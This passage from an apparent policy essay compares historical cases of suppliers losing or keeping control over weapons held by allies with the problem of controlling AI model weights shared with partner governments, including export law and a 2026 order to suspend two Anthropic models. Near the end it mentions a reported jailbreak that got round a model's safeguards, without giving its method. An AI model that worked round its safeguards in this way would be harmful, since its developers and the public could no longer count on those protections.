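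Egypt had also bought about 20 MiG-23s in 1974, when the type was new. It soon put them into storage for lack of support, and then traded them away. The deals were secret, so the figures come from aviation historians rather than official records. By the usual account, China took six MiG-23s and some MiG-21s around 1978 in exchange for spare parts and technical help. The United States took another dozen MiG-23s and 16 MiG-21s in return for weapons and support.

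The US Air Force already had a secret unit for flying Soviet fighters, which became the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron. Many of its first MiG-21s came from Indonesia, another Soviet customer that had changed sides in the mid-1960s. From 1979 to 1988 the unit flew more than 15,000 sorties over Nevada so that nearly 6,000 American aircrew could practise against real Soviet aircraft before meeting them in a war.

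The squadron had the aircraft, but they were hard to use. Its mechanics had no support from the manufacturer and worked out much of the maintenance themselves. The MiG-23 was particularly dangerous to fly. MiG-23 accidents killed one of the squadron's pilots in 1982 and a visiting general, Robert Bond, in 1984.

The Soviet Union had partly protected itself before the break by supplying Egypt with an export version of the MiG-23 interceptor. This version had a radar of the type used in the older MiG-21 and could not fire the long-range missiles that Soviet pilots had. American pilots could learn from Egypt's aircraft how a MiG-23 turned and accelerated, but not how the best Soviet version would fight at long range. A supplier of AI models could similarly give partners a weaker or older version than the one its own forces use.

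### American aircraft from South Vietnam

North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in April 1975, so this was not a case of a partner changing sides. It took over what was left of one of the largest air forces in the world. American sources usually put the number of captured aircraft at 877, a large share of them helicopters. Counts of the F-5 jet fighters among them range from about 70 to more than 110.

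The United States got some aircraft back because South Vietnamese pilots fled in them. Well over a hundred aircraft reached Thailand in the last days of the war, and the Americans shipped many of them out. The United States didn't have to negotiate with the new rulers of Saigon for these, and it had little prospect of recovering any others.

Vietnam flew captured F-5s, A-37 light bombers and American helicopters in its war against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in the late 1970s. Spare parts the Americans had left behind kept some of these aircraft flying until the 1980s.

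It also let the Soviet Union choose items to study. In late 1975 the Soviets loaded an F-5E, the newest version of the fighter, on a ship with two spare engines and ground equipment. Their pilots flew it against Soviet fighters in 1976 and 1977. One of them, Vladimir Kondaurov, later wrote that the F-5E won every mock dogfight against the MiG-21bis, then the latest MiG-21, even though the Soviet aircraft had better specifications. The more powerful MiG-23 did better when it kept its distance. Poland and Czechoslovakia each also received an F-5.

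The F-5 was a cheap fighter that Washington had sold widely, so losing it was less serious than losing an F-14 would have been. But the Soviets still learned something about their own aircraft from it. A rival could similarly use a copy of a model's weights as a benchmark for its own models and find shortcomings that published test scores do not capture.

### Buying back Stingers

The Stinger is a missile that one person can fire from the shoulder at a low-flying aircraft. Between 1986 and 1989 the CIA sent 2,000 to 2,500 of them through Pakistan to Afghans fighting the Soviet army, according to Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars* (2004). When the Soviet Union withdrew in February 1989, the Afghan commanders and Washington lost most of what they had in common, and American officials began to worry that the missiles might be used against airliners.

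In 1990 Congress gave the CIA $10 million to buy the missiles back, and later added much more. Reported prices ran from $80,000 to $150,000 each, or two to four times the factory price of about $38,000 in 1980. The CIA was bidding against arms dealers from Iran and the former Soviet republics, and every commander learned from its high offers what a Stinger was worth. Coll reports that about 600 were still missing in 1996. The Taliban, who by then controlled most of Afghanistan, had 53 and refused to sell, saying they might need them against Iran.

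Soviet troops had already captured Stingers in early 1987, within months of their first use. Iran had also obtained Stingers, about a hundred by some estimates.

Historians disagree about how much the Stinger missile mattered even in the Soviet-Afghan War, for which the CIA supplied it. According to a US Army study, Afghan gunners hit 269 aircraft in 340 shots. Alan Kuperman argued in 1999 that the Soviets soon found countermeasures, and that Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to leave Afghanistan before the Stinger could have had much effect.

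Nobody outside a few governments knows how long the missing missiles kept working. To fire a Stinger, a gunner has to insert a battery unit that also cools the seeker, and these units deteriorate in storage. No old Stinger was confirmed to have brought down an American aircraft during the 2001 attack on Afghanistan. The buy-back and the missiles' age may both have contributed to this.

Each missile the CIA bought back left one fewer in Afghanistan, so even a partial buy-back reduced the danger. Model weights can be copied, so a supplier that bought them back would be paying for the former partner's promise to keep no copies.

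### China after the Soviet withdrawal

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, missiles and technical data. In June 1959 it told China that it would withhold the bomb, and it never delivered it. In July 1960, as relations worsened, it recalled its experts from all of China. By China's count, about 1,390 left within weeks, including more than 200 who had worked in the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union also cancelled some 600 contracts and joint projects.

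By then, Soviet engineers had helped China build a research reactor and a cyclotron, and had supplied the design and much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Many Chinese specialists had trained in the Soviet Union. In 1958 three Soviet weapons designers gave a lecture in Beijing on how to make an implosion bomb work, with explosives squeezing the uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. China also had Soviet R-2 missiles and their drawings, and it launched its own copy in November 1960.

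The Chinese still had to finish the Lanzhou plant, make the uranium gas to feed it, and turn its output into a weapon. Their bomb designers had little more than notes from the lecture, and one number in the notes, for a pressure inside the exploding device, did not match their own calculations. They repeated the calculation nine times over about a year, mostly on hand-cranked calculators. Then the physicist Zhou Guangzhao showed on theoretical grounds that the Soviet number could not be right.

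China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the Soviet experts left. The bomb used uranium from Lanzhou and had a yield of 22 kilotons. China carried out a full test of a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, with essentially no Soviet help. Missile development was slower. The first missile China designed itself crashed in March 1962, and an improved version flew in June 1964.

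How much of this China owed to the Soviet Union is still disputed. Official Chinese accounts have long stressed self-reliance, and the programme's code name, 596, refers to the month of the Soviet refusal. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, describes both the early Soviet aid and the difficult work after 1960. Zhihua Shen and Yafeng Xia, using Chinese and Russian sources that became available later, put more weight on the aid and argue that China could not have moved so quickly without it.

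They disagree partly because nobody knows how long China would have taken to build an enrichment plant alone. The Lanzhou plant supplied the material for the first bomb, so Soviet aid probably saved several years. The Soviet withdrawal then delayed the programme, perhaps by a year or two, but came too late to stop it. By then China had received the parts that were hardest for a poor country to make, and a good team of physicists could work out the bomb design that the Soviet Union had withheld.

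In the early 1980s China reportedly gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had tested in 1966. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network passed what appears to be the same design to Libya, which surrendered the documents in 2004. The Soviet Union had helped start the Chinese programme that produced the design, but it had no say in where the design went.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

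Britain had an atomic bomb project before the United States did. In August 1943 the two governments agreed to combine their work, and about two dozen members of a British mission went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Three years later, when few of its members knew about the wartime agreement, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information with any foreign country.

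A small group of British ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. William Penney, who led the design work, had been at Los Alamos, and he and his colleagues wrote down what they remembered of the American design. They knew much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had largely kept the British out of that part of the project. Britain had some experience from a joint reactor programme in Canada, but it had to design its own production reactors and the chemical plant that separated the plutonium. The first of these reactors started in October 1950.

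Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. The Manhattan Project had needed only about three years from the time the US Army took it over, with no working design to copy. Britain started with most of the design but took nearly twice as long, because it had far less money and building the plutonium industry was the slow part. American help would surely have sped up that work, though there is no good way to estimate by how much.

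Britain's hydrogen bomb is more contested, since the British had learned little about such a weapon during the war. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in 1992 that Britain's claim to have tested one in 1957 was a bluff. Lorna Arnold, who had access to official records, concluded in her 2001 history that the first tests, in spring 1957, were disappointing, but that Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb that November. The United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. It had already begun lending the Royal Air Force bombs that stayed in American custody.

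Britain never changed sides, but some of the shared knowledge still reached the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945, while the sharing was still under way. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy, and no later change in the sharing rules could undo the leak. Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 helped end talks about resuming cooperation with Britain.

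### How weights compare

Model weights resemble an aircraft in some ways and knowledge in others. Like a design, they do not wear out. Egypt had to divide about 20 MiG-23s between the United States and China, but a former partner could give both countries the complete model and still keep a copy.

But anyone who receives weights can use them without understanding how the supplier made them. China had a description of a bomb but needed years of work by physicists, chemists and machinists to build one, and Britain needed reactors. A former partner already running the model needs only a few competent engineers to keep it running.

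The partner still needs chips, and the F-14 case suggests that an embargo on them might work. The number of working F-14s in Iran's fleet fell by half in four years, although Iraq had destroyed only six. The embargo worked as well as it did because F-14 parts came only from the United States and had no other use. The CIA found that it was almost impossible for Iran to buy them. But Iran could get parts for its military Boeing 707s and 747s by re-registering the planes as civilian, and most of its military transport aircraft were still serviceable at the end of 1983, according to the CIA.

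AI chips are more like the Boeings. Nvidia makes many of the best ones, which gives the United States much control over new supplies, but companies all over the world buy them for ordinary business. A model like Kimi K3 also isn't tied to one maker's chips the way an F-14 is tied to its own engines and radar. An embargo might stop a former partner from building a large data centre, but would be much less likely to stop it from replacing a few servers.

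Obsolescence may protect the supplier more than wear does. Fighters improve slowly enough that a 1970s aircraft was still worth bombing in 2026, while a frontier model can fall behind within months. An old copy would soon be poor at competing with the latest models, such as when defending a network against them. Its age matters less for other purposes. A Stinger with a working battery was as dangerous to an airliner in 1995 as in 1986, and a model that can break into badly protected networks can keep doing so until their owners secure them.

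The two nuclear cases are also relevant to how a supplier chooses to share. Iran flew the F-14 for half a century and could still make only a small part of one, because operating an aircraft is not enough to learn how to manufacture it. Having a model's weights reveals even less about how to train it. The British, by contrast, had helped to design the bomb and took that experience home. If a partner's engineers helped to train a shared model, as they might in the allied project that Belfield proposes, they would learn things that the partner could use to build the next one. After a break, the partner would have both the weights and some of the people who know how to build a replacement.

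## Controls that suppliers kept over weapons held by allies

After Iran's revolution, the United States could not disable the F-14s it had sold and could only withhold their parts. Other suppliers have kept more control. Some held back a code the weapon needed to work. Others sold weapons that needed regular deliveries of parts, software or data. Suppliers could also degrade or turn off a service the ally used, such as satellite navigation.

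### American nuclear weapons on allied bases

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies, who would use them in a war. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons until then. People called the arrangement "dual key" because officers of both countries had to act before a launch. The Jupiter missile sites in Italy and Turkey had two physical keys. An American officer held one, and an officer of the host country apparently kept the other in a safe.

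Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent five members to more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries and told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that the custody system was "fictional". According to a history of nuclear weapon locks hosted by Columbia University, inspectors at a German airfield found an armed aircraft ready to take off, guarded by a lone 18-year-old American sentry. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

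*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a second survey made that April, apparently by a State Department observer, concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already attached to aircraft and missiles. American custody of the Jupiter warheads was "essentially symbolic", because the Americans couldn't reach a warhead until the host's soldiers had lowered the missile. At a German base, the American beside each armed aircraft was allowed to use his pistol only to save his own life or if the Germans asked him to, while the German guard next to him had a machine pistol. American control was much firmer at the storage sites, where the weapons were not attached to anything that could deliver them.

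Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which he signed on 6 June 1962, ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in or bound for NATO commands, including American units' weapons. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that fitting them would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

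The lock, which became known as a permissive action link, blocks a weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code. In the first version, an electromechanical switch inside the weapon stayed open until it received a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take the switch, a combination lock would cover the socket for the bomb's arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Either a distant headquarters or the American officer on the spot could hold the number.

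Wiesner expected the locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. He did not think they would fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized. Full protection would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The simplest design, intended for the Jupiters, would have held for only two to four hours against an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart.

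Later designers buried the switch deep in the weapon. They also made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong codes or if someone cut into it, so that it had to go back to the factory. According to a 1987 account quoted on the Columbia page, even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says only that the codes "delay" deliberate misuse. Whoever kept a disabled bomb would still have its uranium or plutonium.

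Fitting the locks took far longer than Wiesner had planned. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when an armed conflict broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks.

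The United States now keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at European air bases, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Six countries host them, and The Aviationist's *Discussions Ongoing to Expand US Nuclear Presence* (2026) reports that Washington is open to adding more. American units keep the bombs until valid orders arrive through both the NATO and American chains of command. During the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut mains power to Incirlik air base, where the United States was thought to store about 50 bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. There is no public sign that anyone tried to take the bombs.

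An unlock code suits a bomb because the ally would need it at most once, and ideally never. An AI model is useful only if it runs every day, and the chips need the weights in readable form while it runs. A lock on a model would therefore have to protect weights that are readable most of the time.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, along with 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 long-range bombers and several thousand shorter-range tactical weapons. It inherited these rather than receiving them from an ally, but it is still the best-known case of a new government holding another state's nuclear arsenal without the means to launch it.

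*Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) states that launch authority was held by Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. The leaders of the four republics with strategic weapons were supposed to decide together over a special telephone line. Yeltsin then allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

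Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a "blocking button" to veto a launch from Ukrainian soil, but they could not build one. According to Budjeryn, Kravchuk could veto a launch only if the general commanding the missiles chose to consult him. But Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that a launch also needed Kravchuk's order. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses both versions. Steven Pifer, who took part in the negotiations as a US diplomat, was unsure what to make of some of the contradictions.

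It is also unclear who guarded the warheads in storage. Budjeryn suggests that a directorate of Russia's defence ministry controlled the sites. But retired Russian officers told Pifer that Ukrainian personnel had sole custody, and that Moscow trusted them largely because Russian and Ukrainian officers had served together. If the officers were right, Russia controlled the launch system but relied on personal loyalty to keep the warheads secure.

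The tactical weapons may not even have had locks. A Russian general who later ran the directorate said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with them until 1993. Polina Sinovets infers that the weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Moscow couldn't be certain they did. This would explain Russia's hurry to remove them. When Kravchuk briefly suspended the transfers in February 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were. Russia had removed all of them by May.

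Sources disagree on whether Ukraine could have taken control of the strategic weapons. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, judges that it could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites unnamed Western analysts who estimate that breaking the codes and gaining full control would have taken 12 to 18 months. That estimate is hard to check and deserves little weight. Pifer stresses that Ukraine had no infrastructure to sustain an arsenal, and that building it would have required large investments during an economic collapse. The Belfer Center and Pifer could both be right, because Ukraine might have been able to bypass the locks but not to service the warheads for decades.

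Ukraine and Russia failed to agree on the strategic warheads in Ukraine in September 1993, and the United States then joined the talks. Under the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate it for their uranium with fuel for Ukrainian reactors. The United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling, and had committed almost $400 million by April 1996, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*. Ukraine also received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

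The launch controls gave Moscow and Washington about four years to arrange the warheads' return, as did Ukraine's lack of a nuclear weapons industry to match its missile factories. They still had to pay for the return. The delay worked in their favor because warheads, unlike model weights, need regular servicing. Russia broke the assurances it had given Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022. A government that a supplier asked to surrender a model in return for promises would therefore have good reason to doubt them.

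### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

In March 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme answered, "There is no kill switch," according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, had already said he had no indication of one and that the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft".

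Nobody has produced public evidence of a kill switch, though the Pentagon and the manufacturer would both want to deny one whether or not it existed. There is also a decent argument against building one, because American pilots fly the same aircraft and an enemy who found the switch might be able to use it against them.

But the aircraft depends on American support. Vansina himself pointed out that F-35 users share a worldwide supply of spare parts. Logistics software, originally called ALIS, tracks each aircraft's parts and maintenance. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which help its sensors recognise enemy radars and other threats. Specialists must update these files as threats change, and most of that work happens in the United States, in some cases with partners' staff. A country that lost this support might still fly its F-35s for a while, but TWZ expects their capabilities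 to be "massively degraded".

Xataka On's *U.S. Denies Kill Switch in Its F-35 Fighter Jets* overstates the effect of this dependence by calling it functionally equivalent to a kill switch. A kill switch would ground the aircraft at once, while a shortage of parts might take weeks or months to have much effect, which could be long enough to fight a short war. The comparison is fairer over a longer period, because the F-35 is hard to keep in working order even with full American support. Scanlon's (2026) *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* reports that Congress's audit office found only 25 per cent of the fleet fully mission capable in fiscal 2025.

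Partners in the F-35 programme have worried for years about their dependence on the United States. US Defense Department documents showed that two of them had threatened to leave (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*). In March 2025 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, put his country's order under review, and Portugal's defence minister voiced doubts about buying the aircraft (Gizmodo, *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*). Even Britain, the most senior foreign partner, depends on Washington for information. In September 2026 it had not seen that year's American report on the F-35's production and modernisation, which the Pentagon had blocked from publication for the first time in two decades (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*).

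Israel is a partial exception. It negotiated the right to install its own electronic warfare equipment and weapons, and it does much of its own maintenance. A country that a supplier particularly wants to please can evidently negotiate terms that make it somewhat less dependent on that supplier.

Turkey lost its F-35s before any had reached Turkey. It had helped develop the aircraft and planned to buy about 100, but it also bought the S-400 air defence system from Russia. The United States feared that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey was out of the programme. Turkey formally had four F-35s by then, but they were at a base in Arizona where its pilots were training, and the United States kept the aircraft and sent the pilots home.

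Removing Turkey was still expensive for the supplier. Turkish companies made more than 900 F-35 parts, and the Pentagon estimated that finding other manufacturers would cost it $500 million to $600 million. It kept buying some parts from Turkey in the meantime. An AI supplier that relied on a partner's data centres or chip factories could have the same problem.

### Exocets in the Falklands War

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in April 1982, it had received only five of the 14 Super Étendard aircraft it had ordered from France, and five air-launched Exocet anti-ship missiles. France imposed an arms embargo and withheld the rest of the order. It also held up Exocets ordered by Peru, which Britain expected to pass them on to Argentina.

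France gave Britain technical details of the missile and the aircraft, and let British pilots practise against French aircraft of the types Argentina flew. John Nott, then Britain's defence secretary, later described the French as Britain's greatest allies in the war.

But France could not stop Argentina from using the missiles it already had. French specialists were due to help make them work with the aircraft but did not come after the embargo, so Argentine navy technicians did the job themselves within weeks. They may have had some French help, since the BBC reported in 2012 that a technical team already in Argentina had stayed and traced faults in three launchers.

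On 4 May an Exocet hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield and killed 20 people. On 25 May another attack sank the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor, with most of the helicopters it carried, and killed 12. Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet on 30 May without hitting anything. Its engineers had also taken ship-launched Exocets off a warship and mounted them on a trailer on shore. On 12 June a missile fired from the trailer hit HMS Glamorgan.

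There is also a story that the Exocet had a kill switch. François Mitterrand's psychoanalyst, Ali Magoudi, wrote in 2005 that the French president had told him that Margaret Thatcher had demanded codes to make the missiles "deaf and blind". Magoudi dated this to early May, about three weeks before the attack on Atlantic Conveyor. If France did hand over such codes, they evidently didn't work, and there is no good evidence that they existed.

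The embargo mattered because Argentina used up a missile with each shot. With nine more it might have sunk an aircraft carrier. Withholding further copies of an AI model would have no such effect. A supplier could more easily follow France's example in giving Britain information. If a former partner was using a model to attack other countries, the supplier could tell those countries how the model tends to behave and which flaws it is good at finding, and could let them practise against its own copy.

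### GPS and Galileo

The US military runs GPS, the satellite navigation system used worldwide. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, while authorised military receivers could use a more precise signal. President Clinton then ended the practice, making civilian GPS roughly ten times more accurate. He said the United States had shown it could instead deny the signal in a particular region.

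The European Commission had proposed an independent satellite navigation system, Galileo, in February 1999. It argued that Europe should not depend on a foreign military system for aviation and other transport. It also wanted European companies to win a share of the growing market for receivers and services.

EU governments released the main development money for Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had restored full accuracy for civilian GPS users. Poor accuracy therefore can't have been the deciding reason, but fear that the United States might cut off the signal altogether could have been. In December 2001 President Chirac of France warned that without Galileo Europeans would become "vassals". That month the US deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, sent European defence ministers his objections to Galileo, which seems to have hardened support for it.

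Industrial interests also explain much of Europe's support for Galileo. Germany and Britain had hesitated over the cost, and governments fought hard over which countries' firms would get the work. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Private investors had pulled out of Galileo earlier that year, yet the EU decided to pay for it with public money. American control of GPS probably gave Galileo its political case, but governments probably would not have paid for so long without the contracts and jobs.

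Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission proposed it. The United States therefore kept much of its control long after its allies decided to escape it.

A supplier can also degrade a service for one user. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that Starshield terminals, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, had stopped working properly above about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted their fast drones. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a personal newsletter, quotes Elon Musk as saying that the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits. Musk also said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Reports differed on who had ordered the restriction. By November the restriction had revived allies' worries about an "emergency button" in the F-35, according to *F-35 kullanacak müttefik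 ülkeler tedirgin* (Makas, 2026).

A company that hosts an AI model for a foreign government could do the same thing, and the government might struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown or a quiet switch to a weaker model from an ordinary fault.

### What could carry over to model weights

Suppliers kept control of a weapon when their own people had physical custody of it, when it resisted tampering, or when the ally needed frequent resupply or had no substitute for it. The table shows how far each of these conditions could apply to an AI model.

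| Source of control | Hosted access | Locked copy | Unrestricted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's staff in custody | Yes | If the partner admits them | No |
| Tamper resistance | Hardly needed | Depends on the hardware | No |
| Frequent resupply | Every request needs the supplier | New versions, and licences if required | New versions only |
| No substitute | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Physical custody was the most effective control for the United States in Turkey's case, because the F-35s were in Arizona. Custodians on the partner's territory are a weaker safeguard, as the Jupiter sites showed. They deter seizure partly because a host would have to attack American soldiers to take the bombs. A few Google technicians at an allied data centre would not deter a new government in the same way, and it could cancel their visas.

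Tamper resistance could work for the hardware that holds a decryption key. Like a late-model bomb, a chip could erase the key after too many wrong attempts or if someone opened it. The chip could not limit attempts on the encrypted file, which the partner can copy and attack elsewhere.

Unlike a fighter, which needs spare parts, a model does not inherently need resupply, although a supplier could create that need by requiring operating licences for the chips. Otherwise, the supplier's main leverage is withholding the next version, which matters little to a government satisfied with what its current copy can do.

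Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, so few allies could build their own alternative as Europe did with Galileo. But a partner that loses an American model can download a Chinese one the same day, an option Europe did not have for satellite navigation in 2002. The strength of a threat to withdraw the American model therefore depends roughly on how much better it is than the Chinese one, and the threat weakens whenever a lab anywhere publishes better weights.

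## Export controls and contract terms for model weights

American AI companies deal with foreign customers under export law and their own contracts. In June 2026 the US government used export law to stop two of Anthropic's hosted models within hours, but it could have done little about a copy that a foreign government already held.

### How export law treats a file

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides which exports need a licence. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

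Sending a weight file from California to a server in London is an export, whether on a drive or over a network. If the British then sent the file to Canada, that would be a re-export, and American rules would still apply because the file came from the United States. The rules also cover in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within one foreign country, such as a health ministry giving its copy to the army. Whether any of these needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

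If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A laboratory in San Francisco might therefore need a licence before letting a French engineer read a model's weights.

BIS normally changes these requirements by publishing a regulation. It can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to invite public comment first. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about chip sales to China.

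These rules all apply to transfers. If a partner received its copy lawfully and then changed sides, it could probably keep running that copy on the same machines for the same purpose without breaking American export law, unless the original licence had set conditions on its later conduct.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States first imposed export controls specifically on model weights in January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. The bureau's reasons included intelligence assessments that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

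The classification covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If an H100 chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach that total.

A company would have needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer such weights anywhere in the world. BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). But an exception would have let companies send weights without a licence to users in 18 places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists them as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea,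 Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have faced the tightest restrictions. All other countries could have imported limited numbers of chips but would have faced the presumption of denial for weights.

The list is a fairly crude guide to whom Washington trusts. It included Britain and Australia, which have both bought Google's air-gapped cloud, but not Singapore or Poland, where NATO and Ukraine run their joint centre at Bydgoszcz. A customer-run copy of a large enough model in Poland or Singapore would apparently have needed a licence or some other exception. The closest allies needed no licence, so BIS would have had no application to which to attach conditions about a future change of government.

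The Bureau of Industry and Security set security conditions for companies that wanted to import chips in bulk for data centres. According to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they had to meet FedRAMP High, an American standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive government data, and requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and AI-specific cybersecurity.

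The rule did not apply to open-weight models. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the most powerful open one, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Each strong open release, such as Kimi K3, would therefore have exempted more of the older closed models, including ones already shared with allies.

The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to King & Spalding, another law firm. Most chips that can train a frontier model are made this way, so a partner that retrained its copy of an American model on Nvidia chips might still have needed American permission to pass on the new weights. According to *Throwing Away the Toaster* in The National Law Review, the rule also presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of weights, which in effect stopped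 cloud companies from renting Chinese customers the computing power to train large models.

None of this was ever applied in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although several later accounts treat it as having ended in May 2025. BIS formally removed most of it, including classification 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

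For 18 months, the United States had a legal control on model weights that nobody enforced. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies could not entirely ignore it, because the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A company that had sent weights to a country not on the list would have had to trust that no later administration would decide to enforce the control.

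After May 2025, BIS could still add items to its list and send "is informed" letters. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS still required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. But with 4E091 gone, no American rule seems to single out model weights as of December 2026. An ordinary closed model probably needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or certain military and intelligence users, or if BIS has told the company by letter that it needs one. A version adapted for a weapon might come under the separate, stricter rules for arms exports.

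### The Anthropic directive

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days, a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both sides' descriptions of it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

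In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours.

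Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had based it partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country, and Commerce didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models had made possible. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

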